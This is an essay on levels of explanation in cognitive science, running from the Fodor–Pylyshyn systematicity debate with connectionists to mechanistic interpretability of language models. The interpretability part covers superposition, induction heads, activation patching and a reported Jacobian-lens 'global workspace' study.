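The same question arose again about Rogers and McClelland's theory of how people know what things are and what they are like. They proposed that this knowledge depends on activity passing between simple units, and that experience gradually adjusts the connections. *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008) defends models that use explicit structures such as categories and hierarchies. It suggests that the two approaches operate at different levels of analysis and may prove compatible, but that structured models are more likely to provide immediate insight.

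Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *A simple model from a powerful framework that spans levels of analysis*, reply that their approach differs from structured statistical models at *all* of Marr's levels, including the goals of the computation. This claim is stronger than the reply to Broadbent, which allowed that two rival models might compute the same function. If two theories attribute different functions to the mind, a system that fits one exactly can't also implement the other exactly.

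Whether the goals differ depends on how we describe them. Suppose a structured model finds the family tree of categories that best explains the known facts about animals, and a network learns to predict an animal's properties from what is already known about it. The two models compute different functions, because one produces a tree and the other produces properties. But a defender of the structured model could say that the tree is only a step towards predicting properties, in which case the two theories have the same goal and differ in their algorithms.

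Cases where the two models predict different properties would be more informative. A tree that classifies bats only as mammals gives no reason to think that bats lay eggs. A network might wrongly predict that they do because bats have wings and fly, like birds. If people made this mistake more often about bats than about dogs, that would count against the simple tree, although its defenders could add a second structure that groups animals by how they move.

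## Which notion of level supports the claim that connectionism is mere implementation?

Broadbent placed networks below psychology because he took distributed storage to be a matter of physiology. Fodor and Pylyshyn reach a similar conclusion by considering how people think. They argue at length that a network could think as people do only by carrying out the operations of a classical architecture. They then suggest, much more briefly, that psychologists would have little reason to care about such a network.

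### Why some thoughts come together

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the ability to understand sentences *systematic* when understanding one sentence brings with it the ability to understand related ones. Nobody who speaks English, for example, understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". They contrast this with learning from a phrase book, where a tourist could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

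They believe that thought is systematic too, even in animals without language. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can presumably also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question but are willing to bet on the answer.

A classical architecture seems to explain these facts easily. Suppose a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. With the verb "loves", this gives 2 × 2 = 4 sentences, and anyone who has mastered the rule can form all four. But if each thought had its own node in a network, with no internal structure, a mind could have one of the four nodes without the others.

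Reasoning works the same way. People who can infer P from P&Q can also infer P from P&Q&R. A network with a separate node for each premise could have a connection for one inference and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that it could even simplify only the premises it had acquired on Tuesdays, but we don't find minds with either of these limits.

They also argue that people can, in principle, think infinitely many thoughts. But a connectionist can deny this, since nobody ever does think infinitely many thoughts, so they put more weight on systematicity. We can set out the resulting argument in six steps:

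1. Thought is systematic: whoever can think one thought can think its structural relatives.
2. Only structured representations, and processes sensitive to their structure, can explain this.
3. So the mind has a classical architecture.
4. So a network that correctly models the mind implements a classical architecture.
5. A psychological theory of a classical architecture can be complete, and psychologists can test it, without facts about what implements it.
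6. So the network *merely* implements the mind, and psychologists can leave it out of their theories.

Step 5 is the claim of autonomy. Without it, the argument ends at step 4, and a network that implements a classical architecture might still explain a lot about how people think.

### What counts as the cognitive level?

Fodor and Pylyshyn first order levels by size, but then define a cognitive level as any level at which states of the system represent the world. This definition doesn't depend on size. If a single neuron represented someone's grandmother, it would be at a cognitive level, while the skull around it would not.

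They use this definition to distinguish relations within a level from relations between levels. The symbol "Mary" is part of the symbol "John loves Mary". Both represent something, so the relation between them is within the cognitive level. If the brain spreads a symbol over a thousand neurons, and no single neuron represents anything, the symbol's relation to the neurons is between levels.

By this standard, most connectionist models are already at the cognitive level, because the modellers specify what units or patterns of units represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn say so too. They thought the connectionist models of their day were wrong as general theories of cognition, and did not regard them as mere implementations.

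Fodor and Pylyshyn offer connectionists four options, one of which is implementation. Connectionists could insist that mental representations have no structure, or accept the structure but explain thinking by association. They could claim only that networks explain a limited range of processes, such as drawing statistical inferences. Or they could present networks as a theory of how brains implement symbol processing, which would require them to redescribe what most of their models do.

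The shift from size to representation doesn't undermine the whole argument, because steps 1 to 4 don't mention size. A classicist can say that the passage on levels makes the simpler point that a system can have different kinds of organization at different levels. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with the VAX, a popular computer at the time. Electrically, a VAX is a network of elements that switch when enough activity reaches them, but it processes its symbols as a conventional computer does. So we can't conclude that reasoning consists of spreading activity just because activity spreads through the brain. This is a good defence whether we order the levels by size or in some other way.

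The shift causes more trouble for step 6. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow, in a footnote, that there may be several levels of representation. In that case, a process can implement another process and still belong to psychology. For example, a child adding on paper uses a carrying procedure that involves representations of digits, and a psychologist has to study that procedure to understand the child's mistakes. If a network's units also represent things, showing that the network implements a symbolic process isn't enough to place it outside psychology.

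### A network that follows a rule

Fodor and Pylyshyn's network, in which an A&B node excites an A node, doesn't implement their tape machine, because its nodes have no parts for a rule to operate on.

A slightly larger network can do better. Suppose it represents A as 01, B as 10 and C as 11. It has two input units for the symbol on the left, one for "&", two for the symbol on the right, and two output units. Each output unit has connections of weight 1 from the matching input unit on the left and from the "&" unit, and it switches on if its total input is more than 1.5.

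For A&B, the units for the left symbol are 0 and 1, and the "&" unit is 1. The first output unit receives 0 + 1 = 1 and stays off. The second receives 1 + 1 = 2 and switches on. The output is 01, which is A. The units for the right symbol have no effect because the rule doesn't use that symbol.

The same four connections turn B&A into B and C&B into C. The three symbols can form nine conjunctions, and a network with a node for each would need nine connections, any of which might be missing. In the new network, the pattern for A is literally part of the pattern for A&B, so the network is a very small classical system. It is much less powerful than the tape machine because it has no room for longer expressions.

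The weights and thresholds of the whole network realize the rule "if there is an &, copy the symbol on the left". A tape machine or a VAX could realize the same rule with different parts. The rule explains why the network produces C when given C&B, and it would explain the same output from a VAX. So in this case levels of realization give some support to the claim that connectionism is *mere* implementation.

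This works only because the network description is below the algorithm. The weights and thresholds specify how this network carries out the step that the rule describes. The network with nine separate connections would give the same nine answers by a different procedure, so in Marr's terms it would be a rival to the rule at the algorithmic level, not an implementation of it. Step 4 of the argument therefore requires the network to reach the right answers in the classical way, not just to give them.

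### Could a network handle structure differently?

Chalmers (1990), in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, argues that the case against networks proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that networks with one unit per concept don't have structured representations, and add that nothing important changes if each concept is instead a pattern over many units. These two kinds cover every network, so the argument, if it worked, would apply even to networks that implement a conventional computer, even though everyone agrees that those networks can have structured representations.

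Chalmers compares this to a scientist who proves that life couldn't have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she has proved there is no life anywhere else. But nothing in her proof explains why the Earth is an exception, so we should suspect that the proof is faulty and may fail for other planets too.

We can state his point with sets. Let *M* be all connectionist models, *L* those with one unit for each concept, *I* those that implement a classical architecture, and *U* those without structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn want to show that *U* contains every model outside *I*. Chalmers thinks that they have established only that

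$$L \subseteq U \subseteq M \setminus I$$

This leaves room for networks that are in neither *L* nor *I* and that have structured representations of some other kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn are a little more careful than this suggests. They say explicitly that a network can have structured representations by implementing a Turing machine. They think a system can't have them if it is connectionist *at the cognitive level*, where the only basic relation between meaningful items is that one excites or inhibits another. That qualification partly supplies the missing exception for networks that implement classical systems. But Chalmers is right that there is a gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a representation spread over many units can still lack structure, but they would have to show that it *must* lack structure unless the network is implementing a classical system.

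Chalmers tried to fill the gap with an experiment. He used a kind of network, developed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, that compresses several patterns of activity into one and can later recover them. It can encode a sentence such as "John loves Michael" in a single pattern. Chalmers reports that networks can operate directly on these patterns, for example turning an active sentence into a passive one. His networks produced the passive sentence's pattern without first recovering the words, whereas a classical machine would take out "John" and "Michael" and put them in new positions.

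If people handle passives in this way, step 4 is false. The network would be sensitive to sentence structure without implementing a procedure that moves symbols around.

The classicist can answer that showing how a network could be systematic doesn't explain why minds *always* are. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a connectionist who decides to build only networks that can represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They reply that this explains nothing unless something in nature enforces the same policy. A similar objection could apply to a network that becomes systematic because a researcher trained it on a suitable set of sentences.

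But a classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could allow "John" only as a subject and "the girl" only as an object. A machine with this grammar would operate on structured symbols, yet it could represent that John loves the girl and not that the girl loves John. To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn have to assume that the mind's grammar allows the same phrases in both positions. As evidence, they cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage in which the structure of a noun phrase depends on whether it is a subject or an object. But this is evidence about which rules people have, and having rules doesn't guarantee having those particular ones.

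Systematicity is still decent evidence for structured representations of some kind. If a mind represents John in roughly the same way whether he is loving or being loved, it is less surprising that a mind able to think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Systematicity is weaker evidence that the mind's processes are classical.

Step 4 also depends on what "implements" means. If a network implements a classical system whenever it gives the same answers, then any network that matches people's reasoning will implement a classical system that matches that reasoning equally well. Step 4 is then easy to accept, but we learn nothing from it about how the network works. If implementing a classical system means going through the same steps as that system, step 4 is an interesting claim, but systematicity alone doesn't establish it.

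### Units as working parts

Even when a network goes through the classical steps, as the one with separate positions for A and B does, we can still ask whether it is *merely* an implementation.

On the mechanistic reading, its units are at a lower level because they are working parts of whatever draws the inference. If we remove the "&" unit, the network can't draw any inferences at all. If we cut only the connection between the second unit on the left and the second output unit, the results are stranger:

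| Input | Output before the damage | Output after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A&B | 01, which is A | 00, which isn't a symbol |
| B&C | 10, which is B | 10, which is B |
| C&A | 11, which is C | 10, which is B |

The network now infers B from C&A, although B isn't in the premise. The rule can't explain this mistake. To explain it, we have to know that the codes for B and C both begin with 1 and that the second output unit no longer switches on. The damaged connection affects every conjunction that starts with A or C, six of the nine. In the network with a separate node for each conjunction, cutting one connection would affect only one inference.

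So a part can be at a lower level than the inference and still explain something about it. Multiple realizability isn't a reason to dismiss the part either. A VAX can realize the same rule as the whole network, but the second output unit only contributes to one digit of the answer, so it doesn't realize the rule.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison with geology has the same problem. They say that some scientists study geological principles and others study molecules, but nobody who models molecules claims to have a new theory of geology that does away with rocks and rivers. They are right, but molecules and atoms are parts of rocks and help to explain their properties. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both carbon. Each atom in diamond has strong bonds to four neighbours in a rigid framework, while each atom in graphite has strong bonds to only three, in sheets that slide over one another.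 Geologists would have trouble explaining why diamond scratches glass and graphite leaves a mark on paper if they ignored these bonds.

Fodor and Pylyshyn might accept all this, since they say that understanding both psychology and its neural basis is better than understanding only one. They worry about researchers who assume that cognition must have the same kind of structure as the brain. But then the analogy with geology supports studying the two together rather than leaving one out.

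They also argue that "implements" is transitive. If a network implements thought, and chemical processes implement the network, then chemical processes implement thought, and so on down to quantum mechanics. They conclude that networks might constrain theories of cognition no more than quantum mechanics does. This doesn't follow, because implementation can hold at every step while the lower levels become less and less informative. For example, an adder's wiring explains its pattern of delays much better than the physics of its transistors does.

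### Are there facts about implementation that psychologists need?

Chater and Oaksford agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They think the real disagreement is about autonomy, and they distinguish two senses in which cognition might be independent of its implementation. In the first, we can specify cognitive processes without mentioning what implements them, as we can with a PROLOG program. In the second, the implementation can't affect cognitive processes. Nobody believes cognition is independent in the second sense, because everyone accepts that implementation affects things like speed and the results of damage. But step 6 seems to depend on something close to it. We might be able to specify a process without mentioning neurons and still need facts about neurons to find out whether people use that process.

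Speed is one example. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so anything people do in less than a second seems to involve at most about 100 steps in a row. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this rules out only the absurd idea that brains implement cognition the way electronic computers do. They add that symbolic processes can run in parallel, and that neuron firings may not be the right thing to count.

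Chater and Oaksford reply with a method for adding two numbers. It subtracts 1 from the second number, adds 1 to the first, and repeats until the second is 0, so 3 and 2 become 4 and 1, then 5 and 0. To add a million to a million, the method must repeat these steps a million times, but most people can give the answer in less than a second. Even if the brain could carry out 10,000 steps in that time, people couldn't be using this method.

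This seems right, and it shows that facts about neurons can count against a psychological theory. But it isn't a problem for classical theories in general, since the carrying procedure adds the same two numbers in seven columns. Chater and Oaksford say that classical algorithms typically need millions of machine operations, so speed is still a challenge for many of them. But a classicist can use the limit on steps to choose between classical theories.

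Brain damage is another example. It rarely destroys one particular memory, and some connectionists take this to show that memories are patterns over many units. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical computer could also spread each memory over a large physical area. Chater and Oaksford answer that this would not explain which mistakes people make. In many networks, similar things have similar patterns, so damage may turn the pattern for "apricot" into the one for "peach". The small network that infers B from C&A makes a similar kind of mistake, but its codes are arbitrary, so B and C need not be related in meaning.

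Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that behavior always depends on both symbol processing and the medium in which it happens, so the symbolic theory doesn't have to explain mistakes by itself. Similarly, they say that which of several rules a person applies might depend on how active each one is, and that this could be a matter of implementation. For example, someone looking for the past tense of "go" might have both "add -ed" and "went" available, and would use whichever was more active.

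Chater and Oaksford think this concedes the argument, since we would then need facts about the implementation to predict what someone will say. They are partly right. If the symbolic theory can't predict whether a child says "goed" or "went", it isn't a complete theory of the child's speech, though it might still be a complete theory of what each rule does once the child has applied it.

Chater and Oaksford also complain that very little of psychology would be left if psychologists studied only proof-like operations on symbols. They say this restriction would exclude research on the limits of memory, and even Marr's work on early vision. The complaint about Marr is unfair, because the edges in his theory represent boundaries in the world and so are at a cognitive level by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition. The complaint about memory is more reasonable, since Fodor and Pylyshyn treat limits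 on memory as separate from what a person knows, and a psychologist who wants to know why some sentences are hard to follow has to study both memory limits and knowledge.

Their most ambitious example concerns everyday reasoning. Fred walks past the window at nine every morning on his way to buy a newspaper. If he has just walked past, it is reasonable to expect him to buy one. But he won't if it is Christmas Day, if someone mugs him, or if he is already reading *The Times*. It seems a classical theory would have to list every such exception in a rule, and nobody could finish the list.

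Chater and Oaksford suggest that networks could avoid some of this work. In an example they take from Geoffrey Hinton and others, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. The patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, so changing the connections for one also affects the other, and the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. Nobody has to write a rule about gorillas, and the network can still learn that gorillas are an exception.

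It isn't obvious how this would help with Fred, since Christmas Day and a mugging have little in common except that both would keep him from his newspaper. The overlap is also probably not a fact about implementation. If the patterns overlap because they represent features that the two animals share, the overlap is at a cognitive level by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, and a symbolic theory that left it out would be missing some psychology. The gorilla example therefore suggests a stronger conclusion than the one Chater and Oaksford draw, namely that the network may be a better theory of the thinking itself.

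Both sides assume that symbols belong at the level of cognition and ask what is beneath them. Bechtel questioned this in 1994, arguing that symbolic models take their ideas from too high a level and connectionist models from too low a level. When someone writes out a proof, the whole person is manipulating symbols, but it doesn't follow that the parts of the person's mind do the same. Neurons excite and inhibit one another, but this doesn't explain how someone remembers a premise or notices that it has the form P&Q. A symbolic theory could be right about the proof on paper, and a network could be right about the neurons, while neither described the mental operations in between. In that case, the network wouldn't implement the symbolic theory of those operations, because that theory would be false.

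## Which explanations of a trained network describe its parts, and which redescribe the whole?

Rumelhart and McClelland decided in advance what each input and output unit of their past-tense network would stand for. Nobody decides this for the internal units of a modern *language model*, a network that learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers choose the architecture and the training data, and training sets billions of weights. Anyone with access to the model can look up each weight without learning how the model answers a question.

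*Interpretability* is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's *mechanistic* branch as looking for mechanisms in roughly Craver's sense.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers could explain this mistake once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. That explanation describes some of CLIP's parts. We could also explain the mistake by describing CLIP as a whole. It learned to predict which text accompanied a picture, and words visible in a picture are probably a good clue to that text.

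### What do interpretability researchers explain with?

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and each of its layers adds something to these vectors. The *neurons* in a layer work on one token's vector at a time, while *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers also explain models in terms of *features*, which are properties that a network represents, often as directions in its activity. A *circuit* is a set of components or features that together produce a particular behaviour.

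We can ask Craver's three questions about each of these, and about the algorithms and tasks that researchers attribute to networks:

| Item | What kind of item is it? | What makes something else higher? | What puts two of them on one level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | The strength of a connection | Having that connection as a working part, as a neuron does | Only the minimum condition: neither is part of the other |
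| Neuron | A unit with an activity | Having the neuron as a working part, as a circuit does | The same minimum condition |
| Attention head | A component that moves information between tokens | Having the head as a working part | The same minimum condition |
| Feature | A pattern of activity, or what the pattern represents | Disputed | Disputed |
| Circuit | Several components or features and their connections | Having what the circuit does as a working part | The same minimum condition |
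| Algorithm | A procedure | Being the function that the procedure computes | In Marr's scheme, both describe how a system computes something |
| Task | A function and the reason for computing it | Nothing, in Marr's scheme | In Marr's scheme, both describe what a system computes and why |

A neuron is part of a circuit, but a circuit isn't part of an algorithm, so neurons, circuits and algorithms don't form a single hierarchy of parts and wholes. If a circuit carries out an algorithm, both descriptions apply to the same thing.

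Even the lowest step, from weights to neurons, differs from the relation between a cog and a clock, because one stored weight can contribute to many neurons at once. In networks that process images, many neurons share the same weights so that they can detect the same shape in different places, much as the serial adder uses one full adder for every column.

Researchers also call a neuron "high-level" if it is in a late layer, which is a level of processing, or if it responds to something abstract. Neither makes it high-level in the part-whole sense.

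Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues started with neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input, finding a circuit with about 50,000 weights across five layers. The earliest neurons respond to small patches of stripes, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. The team used artificial images to test whether the neurons were responding only to particular curved objects, and found that the colour and fill of a curve made no difference. One of the researchers set the weights of a similar network by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way.

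This explanation identifies the part of the classifier that detects curves. It also gives an algorithm for that part as a whole, which is to build curves out of lines. So whether an explanation describes a part or redescribes a whole depends on which system we have in mind. Similarly, a full adder is one part of a four-bit adder and has its own procedure.

### Is a feature a part or a property?

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" inconsistently. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction in its activity, or what that direction represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Only the vehicle could be a working part of the network, because the content is something like a bridge, which isn't in the network.

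It is easy to see how a vehicle could be a part if each feature had its own neuron. But many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by using directions that overlap. They call this *superposition*. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activities can be positive or negative, and represents three features by these directions:

$$v_1 = (1,\;0) \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\;0.87) \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

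We find how strongly the layer represents a feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the results. If the activities are 1 and 0, the three strengths are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The next layer can ignore negative values and detect only the first feature. If the first two features occur together, the activities are 0.5 and 0.87. The first two strengths are then 0.5 each, so the next layer can still detect both, though more weakly. The first unit contributes to all three features, and no feature has a unit to itself.

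A guitar string has similar components. When someone plucks it, it vibrates along its whole length and also in two halves, which sound an octave higher. A light touch at the midpoint stops the first vibration but not the second. We can therefore control the two vibrations separately, even though both occupy the whole string.

Whether a feature is a part or a property depends on what we compare it with. Compared with the units in its layer, it is a property that their activities realize, just as the motion of molecules realizes the soup's temperature. Different activities can realize the same strength. For example, the second feature has a strength of 1 when the units' activities are −2 and 0, and also when they are −0.5 and 0.87.

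The same feature can be a working part when the thing being explained is the model's behaviour. The layer's strong representation of the feature is one stage in producing an answer, and making it stronger or weaker may change the answer.

This stretches Craver's definition a little, because two features of one layer are in the same place at the same time. Kästner and Crook accept this, since they count any structure that serves a specific function as a component, including a distributed representation. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) also lists patterns of activity as components, alongside neurons, layers and circuits. This seems reasonable, but it means researchers can't tell two features apart by location and have to rely on interventions.

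Those interventions may be fat-handed, changing other features as well as the target. If we remove the second feature from the activities 0.5 and 0.87, we get 0.75 and 0.43. This reduces the second feature's strength to 0, but it also raises the first's from 0.5 to 0.75. In a large model, the directions may be almost perpendicular, which would make each side effect much smaller, but there are also far more features to affect.

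Researchers also don't agree on how many features there are. They often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Depending on how they set it up, they may find a few broad features or many narrow ones. For example, they might find one feature for dogs, or separate features for poodles and terriers.

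Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true set of parts. They point out that neuroscientists can explain behaviour by the firing of neurons, and that firing by ion channels, without treating either level as the real one. In their view, the best way to divide a network depends on what researchers want to predict or control. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue instead that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers should try to match it.

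The comparison with ion channels doesn't quite fit the example of dogs and poodles. An ion channel is a part of a neuron, whereas representing a poodle is a more specific way of representing a dog, as being crimson is a more specific way of being red. Still, this gives Williams and colleagues another reason for their conclusion, since something can be both red and crimson, and a network can represent both dogs and poodles. It doesn't follow that every list of features is a good one. If changing the strength of a supposed feature never affects the model's output, the feature isn't a working part of anything the model does. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) cites several studies as evidence that sparse autoencoders are unreliable.

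### Continuing a repeated sequence

An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text so far is "Zel Korin wrote to Zel". The names are invented, so the model can't have learned in training that "Korin" follows "Zel", but it can still predict "Korin". In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give induction heads as an example of a circuit that researchers identified by replacing activity at particular places in a network.

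We can design a simple version by hand with two heads. The first head, which is in an earlier layer than the second, adds a record of the preceding word to each word's vector. The vector for "Korin" then contains the information that this word is "Korin" and that the word before it was "Zel".

The second head is the induction head. At the final "Zel", it compares the current word with the records at all five positions. Let the codes for the four different words be 1000 for "Zel", 0100 for "Korin", 0010 for "wrote" and 0001 for "to". The head multiplies the current word's code by 5. It then multiplies the result by each record, digit by digit, and adds up the products. The record at "Korin" is 1000, so its score is 5. Every other score is 0. The head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

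$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{share of "Korin"} = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4} \approx 0.97$$

Here $s_i$ is the score at position *i*. The head mixes the codes of the five words in these proportions. The mixture is about 97% "Korin", so the model predicts "Korin".

This circuit has at least four levels of mechanism. The top level is the continuation of the sequence. The next level consists of the activities of the two heads, neither of which could continue the sequence alone. The induction head's activity consists of two operations, matching the current word with a record and copying the word found there. Each of these operations depends on individual weights. For example, one weight in the matching operation turns the 1 in the code for "Zel" into a 5. If we change that weight to 0, every score is 0 and each position gets a share of 0.2. "Zel" occurs twice,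 so it makes up 40% of the mixture, and the model predicts that "Zel" will follow "Zel". The model can still continue the sequence correctly after a second "wrote".

The rule "repeat whatever followed this word last time" describes the whole circuit more abstractly and isn't at any of these levels of mechanism. The two heads, with all their weights, realize the rule.

A different circuit could follow the same rule. One head could find the earlier "Zel" and pass on its position, 1. A second could add 1 and copy the word at position 2. This circuit also predicts "Korin", but it never records which word came before which.

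### Changing a component and changing the prompt

The mutual manipulability test requires evidence in two directions. Most interventions on trained networks are bottom-up. In *ablation*, researchers remove or silence a component and check the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, they replace its activity with activity from another run, and in *steering* they add a feature. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the general strategy as altering the parts of a proposed mechanism one by one to learn what each contributes.

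To get top-down evidence, researchers change the prompt and record what a component does. Holtzman and Tan say that interventions on components and prompts are both causal, but at different levels of the system. This doesn't seem right if "level" means a level of mechanism. Changing the prompt, like touching the roundworm's head, intervenes on the beginning of a process, not on a larger whole that contains the component.

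Craver and colleagues' three matched experiments all succeed on the hand-designed circuit. If we delete the record at "Korin", the circuit no longer predicts "Korin". If we write the same record at "wrote", the circuit predicts "wrote". If we change the prompt to "Zel Tarn wrote to Zel", the record appears at "Tarn" and the circuit predicts "Tarn". The record is therefore a working part of how the circuit continues the sequence.

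A prompting study that observes only the model's output provides neither half of the test, because it doesn't record or change any component. Researchers can still use it to find out what they need to explain. Williams and colleagues recommend careful studies of unusual cases and patterns of failure, since these can suggest which algorithm a model uses. Holtzman and Tan add that researchers characterized induction heads after noticing that language models copy text.

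### Words that a model doesn't write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported a finding that they compare to conscious access in people. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, borrows the idea of a *global workspace* from neuroscience. On this theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can use.

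The team looked for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in a token's vector, $h_\ell$, would affect the model's final vectors at that token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, $J_\ell$. The model already has a matrix, $W_U$, that it uses to score every possible next token. Combining the two gives what they call the *Jacobian lens*:

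$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

*Norm* rescales the vector, and *softmax* turns scores into shares, as in the induction head. The result is a ranking of the words this vector tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

The lens replaces all of the model's remaining layers with one average linear calculation. A word near the top of the ranking therefore only suggests what the layer represents, and researchers have to test it on the model itself. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it wasn't in the prompt or the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer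 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

In another example, Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and experiments that replaced the model's activity confirmed the order. This sequence describes how the model as a whole does the calculation, so it is algorithmic in Marr's sense. The representation of 21 in one layer is a working part of that calculation.

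Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* to mean the patterns that can be built from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. The team used a different method to make vectors for unspoken steps such as "spider", then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up only 10–15% of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space through later layers.

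They also found a case where the top-down half of the test would have been misleading by itself. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked the model to do with the passage. They then replaced the "Spanish" representation with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So this representation is a working part of choosing an author but apparently not of continuing the text. Someone who only changed the prompt and recorded the activity might have thought it was a part of both.

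The larger-scale results fit this pattern. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and pick the odd one out from a list. It also did better at mathematics when it could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

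It is better to think of activity in the J-space, the network's workspace, as a component that Gurnee and colleagues identify by its role, in the way that we call an organ a pump. They describe the workspace's contents as sitting "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing", which makes it sound like a higher level. But the J-space and the rest of a layer's activity are components of the same vectors. Neither is part of the other or realizes the other, so the J-space isn't higher in either of the main senses.

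The workspace does have a place in the order of processing. Word directions carry persistent, abstract content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and after that they mostly reflect the next word. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary written while the research was still under way, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also locate the finding in a band of intermediate layers.

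The claim that a model *has* a global workspace is more ambitious because it describes how the whole system is organized. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious about this claim. They don't claim to have found the separate specialized processes that the theory attributes to the brain, and a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass through its layers. They also say the lens captures the workspace only approximately. In its basic form, the lens misses any concept that takes more than one token to express.

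### Do these explanations belong at Marr's implementational level?

Several recent papers place interpretability at different levels of Marr's scheme. Ku and colleagues start at the computational level with the task of predicting the next token. A model that learns this task should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if how common it is has nothing to do with the question. They report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. This is presumably because people write "30" more often.

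This explanation describes the whole model without mentioning its parts. But it depends on distinguishing the task a user sets from the one training sets. The user wanted the number of letters, but GPT-4 wasn't reliably computing it. To find out what function it did compute, we would need to examine more of its mistakes or look inside it, as Bechtel and Shagrir recommend for the brain.

Ku and colleagues treat conclusions that researchers draw mainly from behaviour as belonging to the algorithmic level. For example, models that process images get worse at finding an object with a particular combination of features as the number of other objects grows, which suggests that they process several objects in parallel and mix up the objects' features. Ku and colleagues place neurons, circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementational level.

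Holtzman and Tan agree that mechanistic interpretability is strongest at the implementational level. They think that prompting is strongest at the computational level and that the two meet at the algorithmic level. But one of their examples of implementational work is a study that recovered the algorithm a small network uses to add numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give almost the opposite answer. They take the implementational level to be the multiplications with the weights and the chips that perform them. In their view, researchers already know essentially everything about this level but lack an explanation at the higher levels.

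| | Where does mechanistic interpretability belong? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | Implementational level | It studies neurons, circuits and their activity |
| Holtzman and Tan | Mainly implementational, partly algorithmic | It shows how weights and activity realize functions |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Algorithmic and computational levels | We already know the weights and calculations |
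| Kästner and Crook | A hierarchy of parts within parts | It divides systems into working components |

One reason for the conflict is that Ku and colleagues sort research largely by method. They put studies of behaviour at the algorithmic level and studies of a network's insides at the implementational level. But researchers can look inside a network to find out which algorithm it uses, just as we had to open the box to distinguish the two adders. Ku and colleagues themselves say that such studies have revealed "distributed, multi-part algorithms".

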